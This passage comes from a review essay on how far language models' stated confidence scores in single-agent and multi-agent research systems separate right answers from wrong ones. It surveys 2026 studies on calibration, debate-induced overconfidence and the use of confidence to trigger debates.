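Some developers treat their own systems' scores as diagnostic only. *SciNets* (Dubey, 2026) describes a program that looks for links between papers that don't cite each other. It retrieves up to ten papers on a question, turns their concepts and relations into a network, and traces paths through it. A language model writes up the paths as hypotheses and scores each one from 0 to 1 for novelty, feasibility and testability. Dubey calls these scores "behavioral indicators of model self-assessment" and says they are no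 substitute for expert judgement or for testing the hypothesis.

### One source for the claim and its score

The SciNets prompt calls for three "NOVEL, TESTABLE" hypotheses and, in the same reply, ratings of how novel and testable they are. A model instructed to produce novel, testable hypotheses will tend to rate its output as both. If it generates a well-known idea because it has no information about the paper containing it, it still lacks that information when it generates the novelty score.

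*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) had models rate their confidence in the same answer, presented either as their own reply or as part of the user's message. Every model was more confident when the answer appeared as its own, and the scores were also worse calibrated. This is good evidence of a bias, but recalibration can remove the bias if it is steady. The experiment doesn't show that the scores fail to separate right answers from wrong ones.

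*One Axis, No Brake* (Hu, 2026) tests that more directly. A model answers a multiple-choice question, then answers again after being told that several other agents chose a different answer. Sometimes it abandons a correct answer. For example, one model correctly said that an ice cube melts in a hand because heat moves from the hand to the ice, then switched to the reverse after three peers chose it. A filter that blocked changes only when the first answer was right would be valuable, but it would have to identify which first answers were right. If it uses only the model's own signals, it can't be better than those signals are at picking out the model's correct answers.

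Hu tested confidence signals across six model families and found that the best signal had an AUROC between 0.64 and 0.89, depending on the model and the questions. Combining stated confidence with two measures based on token probabilities did no better than the best of the three alone. A confidence filter strict enough to catch about 95% of the harmful changes also blocked most of the helpful ones. Hu tested open models with at most 72 billion parameters. Stronger models might do better, although in one family the AUROC barely rose as models grew beyond 7 billion parameters.

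All of these values are above chance, so a model's score does contain some information about its answer. The argument from shared origin is still right that asking the same model for more scores adds little. A real improvement requires another source, such as a retrieved document or a laboratory result. *Proxy Confidence* (2026) uses a different source, a second model that computes the probability of the agent's action without querying the agent, but this model may have learned the same mistakes from similar training text.

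### Scores with no outcome or no record

A SciNets feasibility score of 0.7 doesn't correspond to any event that would happen 70% of the time. Dubey does not evaluate whether the hypotheses are correct, arguing that correctness often can't be determined when a claim combines evidence from many papers. Without that evaluation, the score can't be shown to be right or wrong.

A score such as "confidence 6 out of 10" can't be checked unless it predicts a defined outcome. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) tested predictions that could be checked. AI agents analysed the same data many times, and a supervising agent reviewed individual analyses. For each one, it predicted how many of 100 repeat analyses, each with slightly different but reasonable choices, would reach a more positive conclusion. The predictions matched the results only weakly. The rank correlation, where 1 is perfect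 agreement and 0 is none, was 0.34 when the data contained a real effect and 0.18 when they did not. Most predictions fell between 30 and 70, whatever the analysis.

*NoveltyScope* (Tian and Liang, 2026) describes a system that produces both kinds of score. It compares a paper with earlier work: a Prosecutor agent argues for low novelty, and a Defender argues for high novelty. A Judge then gives a score from 1 to 5, and a Critic can ask for one revision. The agents also attach confidence labels, which Tian and Liang describe as "model outputs, not calibrated probabilities" and don't compare with any outcome.

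The paper does compare the novelty score with levels derived from expert reviews, using 50 papers, ten at each of five levels. The four-agent version was off by an average of 1.26 levels with Gemini and 1.16 with Qwen3, compared with 1.48 and 1.22 for a single model. The paper doesn't give a baseline for these figures, but a program that always answered 3 would be off by 2, 1, 0, 1 and 2 levels across the five groups, or 1.20 on average. Only the four-agent version with Qwen3 did better, by 0.04. The scores might still put papers in a roughly correct order, which average error doesn't measure.

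Even if the score is poor, a reviewer can use the system's report to decide whether a claimed contribution is new, which Tian and Liang consider the report's purpose. When the system finds the contribution in an earlier paper, it shows the matching passages side by side, and a program checks that the quotations occur in the sources.

Even a score with a clear outcome may have no track record on similar tasks. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, had agents complete tasks in a simulated shop, a simulated household and copies of real websites, stating their confidence at every step. With GPT-5.1, the final confidence was too high in every combination of task and prompt, but the expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.24 to 0.66. Someone who learned to subtract 24 points in the best setting would still be 42 points too high in the worst.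 This objection applies to most current scores, but not to those with a record on similar tasks.

### Decimal places and the people who read them

A score of 0.92 implies that someone can tell a 92% chance from a 91% chance. To measure the accuracy of claims scored 0.92 to within one percentage point, with the usual 95% confidence, someone would have to check about 2,800 of them:

1.96² × 0.92 × 0.08 ÷ 0.01² ≈ 2,827

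The extra digits do little harm in a file that a program uses to sort claims, but they do more harm in a report if readers take them seriously.

The evidence on readers is mixed. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), about 200 people made decisions with an AI's advice and rated their confidence in each from 1 to 7. Their ratings were about 0.25 points higher when the AI's certainty was high than when it was low, but only about 0.14 points higher when the advice was correct than when it was wrong. Their confidence therefore followed the AI's certainty more than its accuracy, though both effects were small, and the AI may have been more certain about cases that people also found easier.

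High confidence does not always persuade people, however. In a lie-detection experiment, *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), participants' ratings differed more from the AI's when the AI was more confident. When a less accurate AI judged a statement deceptive, the average gap was about 6 points for an indecisive verdict and 40 for a very confident one. Some of that increase is arithmetic, because an extreme rating leaves more room for disagreement. But the gap for very confident verdicts of "truthful" was only about 23 points, so people also seem to have resisted accusations more than other verdicts.

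The text shown with a score may influence readers as much as the score itself. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) reports experiments by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 participants, in which longer explanations made people more confident in a language model's answers but no better at telling which were correct. Showing a transcript of a multi-agent debate next to a score of 0.92 may have a similar effect.

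### Whether to withhold the scores

A stricter position is that systems should not show uncalibrated scores at all. A 2026 paper by Rajeev Kesana comes closest to arguing for this. It is on Zenodo, a repository that doesn't peer-review its contents. Kesana built a debate system from four leading models and had it debate whether it deserved to be called truth-seeking, in twelve runs over three days. Two of the conclusions were that all confidence scores are "epistemically unjustified" without calibration against known answers, and that precise numbers misrepresent a shallow analysis. Kesana's summary proposes a component called CalibrationGate but does not explicitly call for withholding scores.

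Twelve runs of one system are very little evidence for a general claim about debate systems. The conclusions also come, awkwardly, from the kind of debate that readers should distrust if those conclusions are right. Still, nobody should take an unchecked score at face value, and that point about calibration doesn't depend on the runs. The score may still help checkers decide which of two claims to check first, and they would lose that help if it were withheld.

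There is a case for leaving the scores out of the final report, where readers can't see how the system produced them. *Controlling Uncertainty and Hallucination Risk in Multi-Agent Fact Verification* (Kostka and Chudziak, 2026) regards existing measures of consensus and uncertainty as useful heuristics, but points out that they offer no statistical guarantee about errors once a system is in use.

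### How well diagnostic use works

Results from Matsnev's agents show that a confidence score can be useful for ranking attempts, but also that its value is easy to misjudge. On shopping tasks with the simplest prompt, GPT-5.1 succeeded 32% of the time with an average final confidence of about 80%. The score was far too high as a probability of success, but it ranked attempts well, with an AUROC of 0.86. The AUROC was almost as high on household tasks, at 0.85, but only 0.42 on the copies of real websites, slightly worse than chance. Each figure comes from 100 tasks, so it could easily be off by several points.

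Matsnev also scored each attempt by multiplying the confidences from all its steps. On household tasks this score had an AUROC of 0.91, but replacing the confidences with random numbers between 0 and 1 gave 0.92. Failed attempts took more steps, and multiplying more numbers below 1 gives a smaller product, so the score mostly reflected the number of steps. (The paper's formula also takes a root to adjust for length, but the reported calibration errors fit the plain product.) Dividing 1 by the number of steps gave an AUROC of 0.96. The ranking was useful, but almost none of that came from the model's confidence. Anyone who uses a score this way should first check whether a simple measure such as length works equally well.

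A score can be more useful when it refers to one specific fault. Matsnev removed details from half the tasks, for example by asking the agent to put "a mug somewhere", and allowed the agent to ask for clarification. One version of the agent gave a single confidence score. Another also rated how incomplete the request was, and had to ask for clarification when that rating reached 0.5. On household tasks, GPT-5.1 asked for clarification on 26% of the incomplete requests with the single score and 48% with the separate rating, and 94% of its questions with the separate rating were justified. On shopping tasks, it still asked for clarification on only 11% of the incomplete requests. An unnecessary question does little harm in this use, since it takes the user a few seconds to answer.

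Systems can also use confidence to decide when a debate is worth the extra computation. Fan, Yoon and Ji (2026), in *iMAD*, found that debates among three agents used roughly four to six times as many tokens as a single agent. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, debate corrected 11.9% of the answers and changed 6.6% from right to wrong. Ideally, a system would start a debate only when the first answer is wrong and debate can correct it, but confidence is at best a signal of whether the first answer is wrong.

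The iMAD system makes one agent answer, argue against its own answer, and state its confidence in both sides. A small neural network combines these confidence scores with 41 features of the question and the response, such as the number of hedging words, and decides whether to start a debate. The table compares iMAD's accuracy, in percent, with that of DOWN, an earlier system that starts a debate when confidence is below 0.8. The last three benchmarks consist of questions about images.

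| Benchmark | Single agent | Debate every time | DOWN (confidence only) | iMAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 76.6 | 81.9 | 79.2 | 82.0 |
| MMLU | 86.8 | 89.5 | 88.3 | 89.2 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 71.3 | 76.4 | 72.6 | 84.8 |
| OKVQA | 88.3 | 89.8 | 88.1 | 90.3 |
| VQA-v2 | 77.5 | 81.0 | 78.6 | 81.3 |
| ScienceQA | 86.0 | 89.4 | 87.0 | 90.8 |

Fan, Yoon and Ji conclude that confidence alone is an unreliable trigger, and iMAD beat DOWN, the confidence-based method, in every comparison. The comparison somewhat favours iMAD, because its network was trained on labelled answers from two other datasets while DOWN used a fixed threshold. Confidence also worked better than their conclusion implies. If DOWN's debates used as many tokens as ordinary ones, its extra tokens on MedQA would be enough to debate about one question in eight. Debating that share of questions at random would have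 added about 0.7 points, while DOWN added 2.6.

The most useful numbers for finding faults in the pipeline may be ones that don't measure confidence. SciNets measures how much of a path through its network is kept when the model writes it up as a hypothesis. If the path has five concepts and the written explanation connects only two, the drop rate is 1 − 2/5, or 0.6. Dubey found that longer and more varied paths tended to lose more of their links. A high drop rate shows where the process went wrong, and anyone can check the rate by comparing the path with the text.

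A confidence score may not reflect such a fault because the system computed the score before the fault arose. In *Grading the Narrators* (2026), researchers assigned confidence scores to claims and then corrupted some of the claims. The average score was 0.853 for corrupted claims and 0.848 for clean ones. This result was built into the design, and the paper says it is not evidence about genuine self-assessment. But the same thing would happen in a real system if the proposer scored a claim about drug D and the report writer later changed the dose without rescoring the claim.

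*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) concludes that a model's stated confidence is not reliable enough for the model to discard its own faulty reasoning steps without outside help.

### What happens to the unchecked claims

Supporters of using scores as evidence have a good reply, which is that a score cannot be useful for sorting claims by correctness without also being evidence. Low-scoring claims are worth checking first only if they are wrong more often than high-scoring ones. A score that ranks claims better than chance has likelihood ratios that differ from 1, so it is evidence by the definition in the first section.

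The reply is correct, so diagnostic scores do have some evidential value. But using scores diagnostically still differs from using them as a substitute for checking in how people treat the claims they don't check. System Y from the first section gave 90% to 50 claims, of which 10 were false, and 70% to another 50, of which 30 were false. A team with time to check 50 claims should start with the 70% group, where it will find 30 of the 40 false claims, compared with about 20 if it picked 50 at random. One in five of the unchecked claims is still false. The team has used the score diagnostically if it labels those claims as unchecked, but as a substitute for checking if it publishes them as findings because they scored 90%.

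In an automated system, this can happen without anyone deciding it. On MedQA, iMAD skipped the debate for 86.5% of the questions and returned the first answer, which was wrong in about 18% of those cases. That may be acceptable for exam practice, where the alternative is to run thousands of debates that change nothing. In the leukaemia example, a laboratory could reasonably use the scores to choose which of fifty drugs to test first, since a bad ranking would waste some weeks of work. But whatever the score, it could not report that drug D kills leukaemia cells until it had tested the drug.

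## Whether an agent's stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones

A group's score is built from the scores of single agents, so it matters how well those scores separate right answers from wrong ones. In Hu and Matsnev's experiments, the agents' scores ranged from slightly worse than chance to quite good at this.

Saurav Kadavath and colleagues (2022) introduced the P(True) method from the first section and, according to *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026), found fairly good calibration for large models on many tasks. Katherine Tian and colleagues (2023) studied verbalised confidence. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) reports that when they asked GPT-4 for four candidate answers with a probability each, instead of one answer, its ECE fell on two sets of questions and rose on a third. Miao Xiong and colleagues (2024) reported that stated confidence mostly lies between 80% and 100%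 and is usually a multiple of five.

### Three ways of asking the same model

If a model has a stable estimate of how likely it is to be right, that estimate should stay about the same when someone asks for it in a different way. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) tested this in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, a pre-registered audit in which they fixed their hypotheses and pass marks before seeing the results. They asked each of five Qwen2.5 models 500 questions from each of six sets, three factual and three mathematical, for a total of 15,000 answers.

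The model indicated its confidence in each answer in three formats. It gave a whole number from 0 to 100, picked one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and chose whether to answer or pass after being told that a correct answer would earn 1 point, a wrong one would lose 2 and a pass would earn nothing.

The criterion was a rank correlation of at least 0.60 between any two formats. The correlation was 0.13 between the number and the labels, −0.07 between the number and the pass decision, and 0.25 between the labels and the pass decision.

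Part of the explanation is that the number hardly varied. The model gave 90 or above in 13,121 of the 15,000 answers (87%), and a nearly constant score can't correlate strongly with anything. The first two correlations therefore show only that the 0–100 number didn't reflect a stable estimate, not that the models lacked one. The models' decisions to pass are harder to explain. With a probability *p* of being right, answering earns *p* − 2(1 − *p*) points on average, which is positive only when *p* is above two thirds. A model that is at least 90% sure should therefore always answer, yet the models still passed 27% of the time after giving a number of 90 or more.

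All five models have at most 7 billion parameters, but newer and larger models are also sensitive to the format. Jhang asked models for the probability that a statement was true, either as a single estimate or as five estimates with weights. In all 15 set-ups, which included GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, asking for five estimates reduced the share of probabilities at the very ends of the scale, by 6.5 to 39 percentage points. Without true probabilities to compare against, Jhang's study can't establish which format is more accurate, but a correction fitted to one format may not suit the other.

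### Better calibration with half the resolution

Ghosh and colleagues also compared stated confidence with the agreement score of ten samples from the same model and with the output of a probe. The probe is a simple classifier that reads the model's internal state just before it starts to answer, and it was trained to predict whether the ten samples would disagree. All three signals were available for 842 test questions, of which the models got 28% right.

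| Signal | ECE | Resolution (higher is better) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalised confidence (labels) | 0.033 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.034 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement of ten samples | 0.068 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Someone choosing by ECE would pick verbalised confidence, although the agreement score had twice the resolution. Giving every answer a confidence of 28% would have produced a Brier score of 0.202 on these questions. Verbalised confidence lowered this by 0.031 and agreement by 0.056, but agreement took about ten times as much computation.

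The table shows the models' confidences after Ghosh and colleagues recalibrated them separately for each combination of model and question set. In nine of the ten combinations, the corrected score never went above 0.50. The good ECE comes largely from this correction, which moved a weak signal close to the share of correct answers, much like System X in the first section.

The correction may even make confidence scores look better at separating right answers from wrong ones than they are. A score fitted to each question set partly reflects how hard that set is, so some of the separation could come from telling easy sets from hard ones. Verbalised confidence and the probe correlated at only 0.09 before the correction and at 0.83 after it, and Ghosh and colleagues attribute most of that rise to differences in difficulty.

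The probe has a similar weakness, because its signal may depend more on the question than on the answer. On factual questions, a classifier that saw only the words of the question usually did as well as the probe did at the earliest layer where the probe worked.

Stated confidence may be a weak sign of correctness because it reflects whether a model will stand by its answer. Tran describes an experiment by Kumaran in which a model answered, stated its confidence, and later decided whether to give the answer to a user or withhold it. The stated confidence predicted that decision better than it predicted whether the answer was correct, while recalibrated token probabilities tracked correctness. A high score may therefore be useful to know in a debate without being evidence that the answer is right.

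### Agents that predict their own success

Agents in a research system do longer tasks than answering a question, so their confidence has to cover a whole chain of actions. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of substantial changes to real software projects. Another agent, running on the same model, estimated the probability of success either before the work began or after seeing the finished patch (the proposed change to the code). This second agent could read files but not run tests, so an agent that could run them might estimate better.

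| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate after, ordinary review | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average estimate after, bug-finding review | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after, ordinary review | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after, bug-finding review | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

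In an ordinary review, Gemini's average estimate of its chance of success was 77%, but only 22% of its patches worked. Its estimates were almost no higher for the patches that worked than for those that failed. Recalibration could lower the estimates, but the bigger problem is the poor AUROCs, which measure how well the estimates separate successes from failures.

Estimates made before the work separated successes from failures slightly better than those from an ordinary review afterwards, although the agent knew less. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a finished patch looks plausible and distracts the agent from how hard the task is. Before trying to add support for a new dark-mode setting to a web browser, one agent gave a 45% chance of success and noted that it might not know the setting's exact internal name. After seeing a tidy patch, it gave 82%, but the patch failed. The explanation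 is believable, but the evidence for it is thin. With 100 tasks, the 95% interval for GPT's AUROC ran from 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and from 0.46 to 0.70 after it. None of the three differences is statistically significant, though they all point the same way.

Estimates made during the task weren't much better at separating successes from failures. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, which was below its real success rate. The fall was slightly larger on tasks that succeeded, so it doesn't suggest that Claude was noticing trouble. GPT's estimates fell about equally for successes and failures. Only Gemini's became more informative, with the AUROC rising from 0.49 to 0.64.

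The bug-finding review resembles the critic's role in a multi-agent system. Its prompt told the agent to look for faults before estimating, and the results depended on the model. GPT's estimates fell by 11 points on patches that worked and 12 on patches that didn't, so the prompt made GPT gloomier without making it more discerning. Platt scaling of the ordinary estimates reduced the ECE to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for bug-finding. (With an AUROC of 0.58, such a correction must put most scores fairly close to 35%.)

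With bug-finding review, Claude's estimates fell by 16 points for patches that failed and 8 for those that worked, and Gemini's fell by 18 and 5. A useful critic should lower its estimates more for failures, as both did. For example, one reviewer gave 85% to a failed one-line fix in a library catalogue's search code. The bug-finding reviewer traced the code further, found that a later step would still drop the new field, and gave 25%. The differences between failures and successes could still be due to chance (*p* = 0.09 for Claude and 0.18 for Gemini). Bug-finding review also cost $0.52 per task instead of $0.23.

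Kaddour and colleagues found that using a different model as the critic did not help separate good patches from bad ones, though they tested this on only 25 tasks. GPT and Gemini were both overconfident about their own patches and each other's. GPT rated its own patches 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own.

### Token probabilities within a debate

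Token probabilities don't depend on how a confidence prompt is worded, but it is unclear what they measure. Keramati, Cheok and colleagues (2026), in *The Confident Liar*, recorded them in debates between two GPT-4o-mini agents about how to score school essays. The Constructor argued for a range of scores, and the Auditor looked for weaknesses in that argument. An LLM judge, GPT-5-mini, then rated each agent's reasoning and flagged critical failures such as invented evidence or a breach of the agent's instructions.

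Higher token probabilities went with better ratings, but much more so for the Constructor (average rank correlation 0.34) than for the Auditor (0.18). Token probabilities detected critical failures with an AUROC of 0.80 for the Constructor and 0.63 for the Auditor. One plausible reason is that there are many legitimate ways to criticise an essay, so a good criticism is less predictable word by word than a good defence. If that holds elsewhere, it is a mistake to treat the proposer's and the critic's token probabilities as equivalent.

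All of these figures are probably somewhat high, because Keramati and colleagues summarised the probabilities in many ways, such as their average over the first tokens or their spread over the last ones, and reported the strongest result for each entry. More importantly, the outcome being predicted was the judge's opinion of the reasoning. The study's plan includes a comparison with the correctness of the final answer, but the published results don't. An AUROC of 0.80 here therefore shows that token probabilities predict what GPT-5-mini will flag, but not that they separate right essay scores from wrong ones.

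### A detector outside the model

If a model's own signals are weak, a separate detector might do better. *Surprise as a Signal for Plasticity and Metacognition* (Mouchon, 2026) describes one built for a system that learns facts from its user. The detector measures how closely a question matches the facts in the system's memory. When the match is poor, the system prompts the language model to say the subject is new to it and ask for an explanation.

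Mouchon taught the system 15 concepts and held back another 15, some invented, then tested how well different signals told the two groups apart. Over eight such draws, the detector had an average AUROC of 0.97, while the model's stated confidence had 0.62. The model's token probabilities for "yes, I know" and "no" had an AUROC of 0.29, so by that measure the model tended to be more confident about the concepts it had not learned.

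The comparison favours the detector, because it tests whether a concept is in the memory, and the detector works by searching that memory. It also doesn't measure whether an answer is right. In the leukaemia example, a detector like this could report that the system's library contains papers on protein P. That would be useful, since an agent with no relevant papers is more likely to be guessing, but the claim about drug D could be false however many papers there are. Mouchon calls the system a proof of concept, and its language models have 7 and 12 billion parameters.

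### Results for frontier models

Much of this evidence comes from small or older models. More capable models vary more in their results, and the best do considerably better. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, asking each question three times. A quarter of the questions involved precise calculation, a quarter physical situations, and a quarter the exact wording of well-known books. The rest were deliberately unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. One human volunteer answered the same questions with internet access and a minute for each.

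The last column below, which is not from the study, shows the Brier score each model would have had if it had given its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer. A model's stated confidence adds information only if its actual Brier score is lower than this.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score with constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
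| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.141 | 0.149 | 0.190 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.8% | 0.110 | 0.183 | 0.207 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tie on the Brier score, but Gemini's score is partly due to answering more questions correctly. Opus's stated confidence is more informative, improving the Brier score by 0.079 over giving every answer the same confidence, compared with 0.040 for Gemini. At the bottom of the ranking, replacing every Flash-Lite confidence score with 55% would have given a better Brier score. Newer models were not always better, since Flash-Lite did worse than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. Within a generation, the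 larger model always had the better Brier score.

These questions probably make it easier to separate right answers from wrong ones than it would be in research. A model that only recognised the unknowable questions and gave them 25% confidence would score fairly well, but a list of hypotheses about leukaemia has no such obvious group.

A test closer to professional work gave mixed results. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) had models answer 41 questions, three times each, from a folder of invented financial documents. When the folder held only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol gave all 123 answers a confidence of 90 or more, averaging 98.5, and 83% were right. Because every right answer and every wrong one scored 90 or more, such a score had a likelihood ratio of 1, like System X's 60%.

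Claude Fable 5 did better on the same questions. It stated a confidence of 90 or more for 97 answers, of which 95% were correct, and 80 to 89 for another 20, of which 65% were correct. The top range included 92 of its 110 correct answers and 5 of its 13 wrong ones, so a correct answer was about 2.2 times as likely as a wrong one to be in that range (the likelihood ratio). When Sánchez added the irrelevant documents, so that the models had to search, 89% of the answers in the top range were correct and the likelihood ratio was about 1.9.

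These ratios are rough because there were only 13 wrong answers, and the automatic grader sometimes rejected correct answers over formatting, such as "$8.4M" where it expected "$8.4 million". Across all six models in the study, 72% of the wrong answers in the larger folder had a confidence of 80 or more, but a provisional regrading reduced that to about 50%. GPT-5.6 Sol's overconfidence may therefore be smaller than it looks, though its confidence scores would still be clustered together after regrading.

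The figures for small models are thus a poor guide to those for newer models. GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence scores clustered at 90 and above, as the Qwen models' did, but Opus 4.6's covered the whole range and rose with accuracy. A model's confidence scores can also be reliable on one kind of task and unreliable on another. Claude Opus 4.5's ECE was 0.14 on ConfidenceBench and 0.13 on filling gaps in proofs, according to *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026). When it reviewed finished patches in the study by Kaddour and colleagues, its ECE was 0.37, and its estimates separated working patches from failing ones barely better than chance.

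## What discussion between agents does to their confidence

In many multi-agent systems, an agent states its confidence once on its own and again after reading the other agents' answers. The second score should be better evidence because the agent has seen objections to its answer, but only if discussion raises confidence in correct answers and lowers it in wrong ones.

### Bets on winning a debate

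Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, held 60 debates among ten language models on six policy motions. In each debate, two models each gave an opening speech, a rebuttal and a closing speech. They wrote their openings at the same time. After every speech, each model placed a private bet from 0 to 100 on its own chance of winning. When it placed its later bets, it had read the opponent's speeches from earlier rounds but not from the current one.

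Each debate has one winner and one loser, so the models as a group win exactly half the time, and calibrated bets would average 50%. The average should stay there from the opening to the closing, because an argument that helps one side hurts the other equally. Any average above 50% is therefore overconfidence, and detecting it doesn't require an answer key or a judge. This is useful because policy motions have no answer key, and the six AI judges that Prasad and Nguyen tried were unanimous only 38% of the time.

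The average bet was 72.9% after the opening and 83.3% after the closing. The table also shows three variants in which a model debated a copy of itself.

| Set-up | After opening | After rebuttal | After closing | Debates with both sides above 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 77.7% | 83.3% | 61.7% |
| Copies, told the opponent was equally capable | 64.1% | 69.1% | 75.2% | 35.0% |
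| The same, with bets visible to both sides | 63.5% | 69.4% | 74.2% | 33.3% |
| Copies, told the chance of winning was exactly 50% | 50.0% | 55.8% | 57.1% | 0% |

Prasad and Nguyen call it a logical impossibility for both sides to be above 75%. That is slightly too strong, because each model has just written a speech that the other hasn't read, and two calibrated models with different information could sometimes both be that confident. But this could happen in at most a third of debates. Calibrated models must win at least three quarters of the bets they place above 75%. When both sides bet that high, one of them loses, so for each such debate there must be at least two others in which only the winner bet high. In the main experiment, both sides were above 75% in 61.7% of debates, well over that limit.

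The opening bets were corrected when the models were told that their odds were even, but the average still rose by 7 points. Two of those points may have been a correction, because Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen-Max had opened at 36% and 43% despite the instruction, and bringing both up to 50% would have raised the average by that amount. A correction would not explain the other 5 points.

People are overconfident about debates too. Prasad and Nguyen cite a study by Jonathan Meer and Edward Van Wesep in which American college debaters put their chances of winning at 65% on average. How much the models' confidence rises during a debate depends on the prompt. When the prompt asked them to consider why the opponent might win, their average confidence rose only from 67% to 70%, which was still 20 points too high.

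However, the models were defending assigned sides, and their bets predicted the verdict on the speeches, so a bet could be accurate even when the winning side was mistaken. The instructions also required each closing speech to explain why the speaker's side won, which may have raised the bet that followed. Testing whether discussion raises confidence in wrong answers requires questions with known answers.

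### Confidence in answers that turn out wrong

Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, ran groups of agents 7,300 times on tasks that included medical exam questions, financial calculations, ethical judgements and programming. The agents used open-weight models with 3 to 120 billion parameters. In most tasks, each agent first answered alone and stated its confidence. It then read the other agents' answers, confidence scores and explanations, and could revise its answer in up to four more rounds. Of the 7,300 runs, 3,543 ended with a wrong answer.

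| | Discussions that ended right | Discussions that ended wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in confidence, first to final round | 5.5 points | 10.5 points |
| Confidence in the final round | 93.1% | 89.3% |

Confidence rose almost twice as much in the discussions that ended wrong as in those that ended right. If both rows cover the same runs, average confidence in the first round was about 88% for discussions that ended right and 79% for those that ended wrong. That 9-point gap shrank to less than 4 points by the end, so the final scores distinguished the two groups less well than the first-round scores.

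Confidence also had more room to rise in discussions that ended wrong, where it started 21 points below 100%, compared with 12 points in those that ended right. In both groups, that gap shrank by a little under half. Discussion may simply have pushed confidence towards 100% at about the same rate whether the answer was right or wrong. Agents that changed their answer also became more confident, by 10.6 points in discussions that ended right and 7.4 points in those that ended wrong.

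Some of the rise in confidence might come from being asked again rather than from the other agents. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, used a control that can separate the two effects. Ten copies of a small model either read each other's reasoning before revising their answers or received the same request to revise with only their own earlier answer. Debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as revising alone and was no more accurate. The confidence figures from Pitre and colleagues have no such control, so they don't prove that the other agents caused all of the rise.

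Averages also don't show how well individual scores separate right answers from wrong ones. In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, Ji (2026) measured this with three GPT-5.5 agents that judged whether a text supported a claim. The AUROC of their stated confidence rose from 0.535 before discussion to 0.606 after it, so discussion made the scores somewhat more informative, but they were still weak. Verdicts with a confidence of 0.9 or more were right about 58% of the time, compared with 63% for those between 0.6 and 0.7. An agent's confidence after discussion correlated much more strongly with its own earlier confidence (0.69) than with whether it was right (0.10).

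Confidence can also fall after discussion. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) tested models that judged debates rather than taking part in them. Average confidence fell by 3.3 to 4.7 points after the debate in all seven set-ups with several judges. The researchers had first induced a belief in the judges, and confidence was 10 points higher for answers that matched this belief but only 3.5 points higher for correct answers. After the judges deliberated with each other, the AUROC was 0.44 and 0.48 in the panels without diverse judges, slightly below the chance level of 0.5. Lower confidence after a debate therefore doesn't guarantee that the scores are more informative.

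### How a group settles on a wrong answer

Pitre and colleagues describe two patterns that could explain why agents grow more confident in wrong answers. The first is premature consensus, in which agents converge early or follow the majority without checking the answer independently. Suppose five agents consider whether drug D blocks protein P. Three guess that it does because it resembles another drug, and two doubt it. In the second round, the two doubters read three confident explanations and switch. In the third, every agent sees that the other four agree with it and raises its confidence. The group now agrees unanimously at 90%, although its only evidence is still the resemblance to another drug.

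A language model that labelled the transcripts found premature consensus in 71% of discussions that ended wrong and 20% of those that ended right. These figures aren't quite comparable, because the labelling procedure presupposed a failure in the wrong discussions but hid the outcome of the right ones. In a smaller set of 304 discussions, half of them right, the procedure hid every outcome. The model found premature consensus in 134 of these, split almost evenly between right and wrong. This weakens the claim that premature consensus leads to wrong answers, but it fits the confidence figures well, since agents that agree without checking would become more confident whether their answer was right or wrong.

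The second pattern is the suppression of correct minorities. In 13.5% of runs, at least one agent in the minority started with the right answer but the group finished with a wrong one. In only 5.8% did the group end up right after such a start. Larger groups did worse:

| Agents | Correct minority prevailed | Correct minority overridden |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.9% | 11.4% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 14.7% |
| 7 | 2.5% | 17.7% |

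A larger group is more likely to include an agent with the right answer, which may explain part of the increase in the last column but can't explain the fall in the middle column. Someone who reads only the final answer and its confidence won't know that an agent disagreed at the start, or why it stopped disagreeing.

### What an agent does with another agent's number

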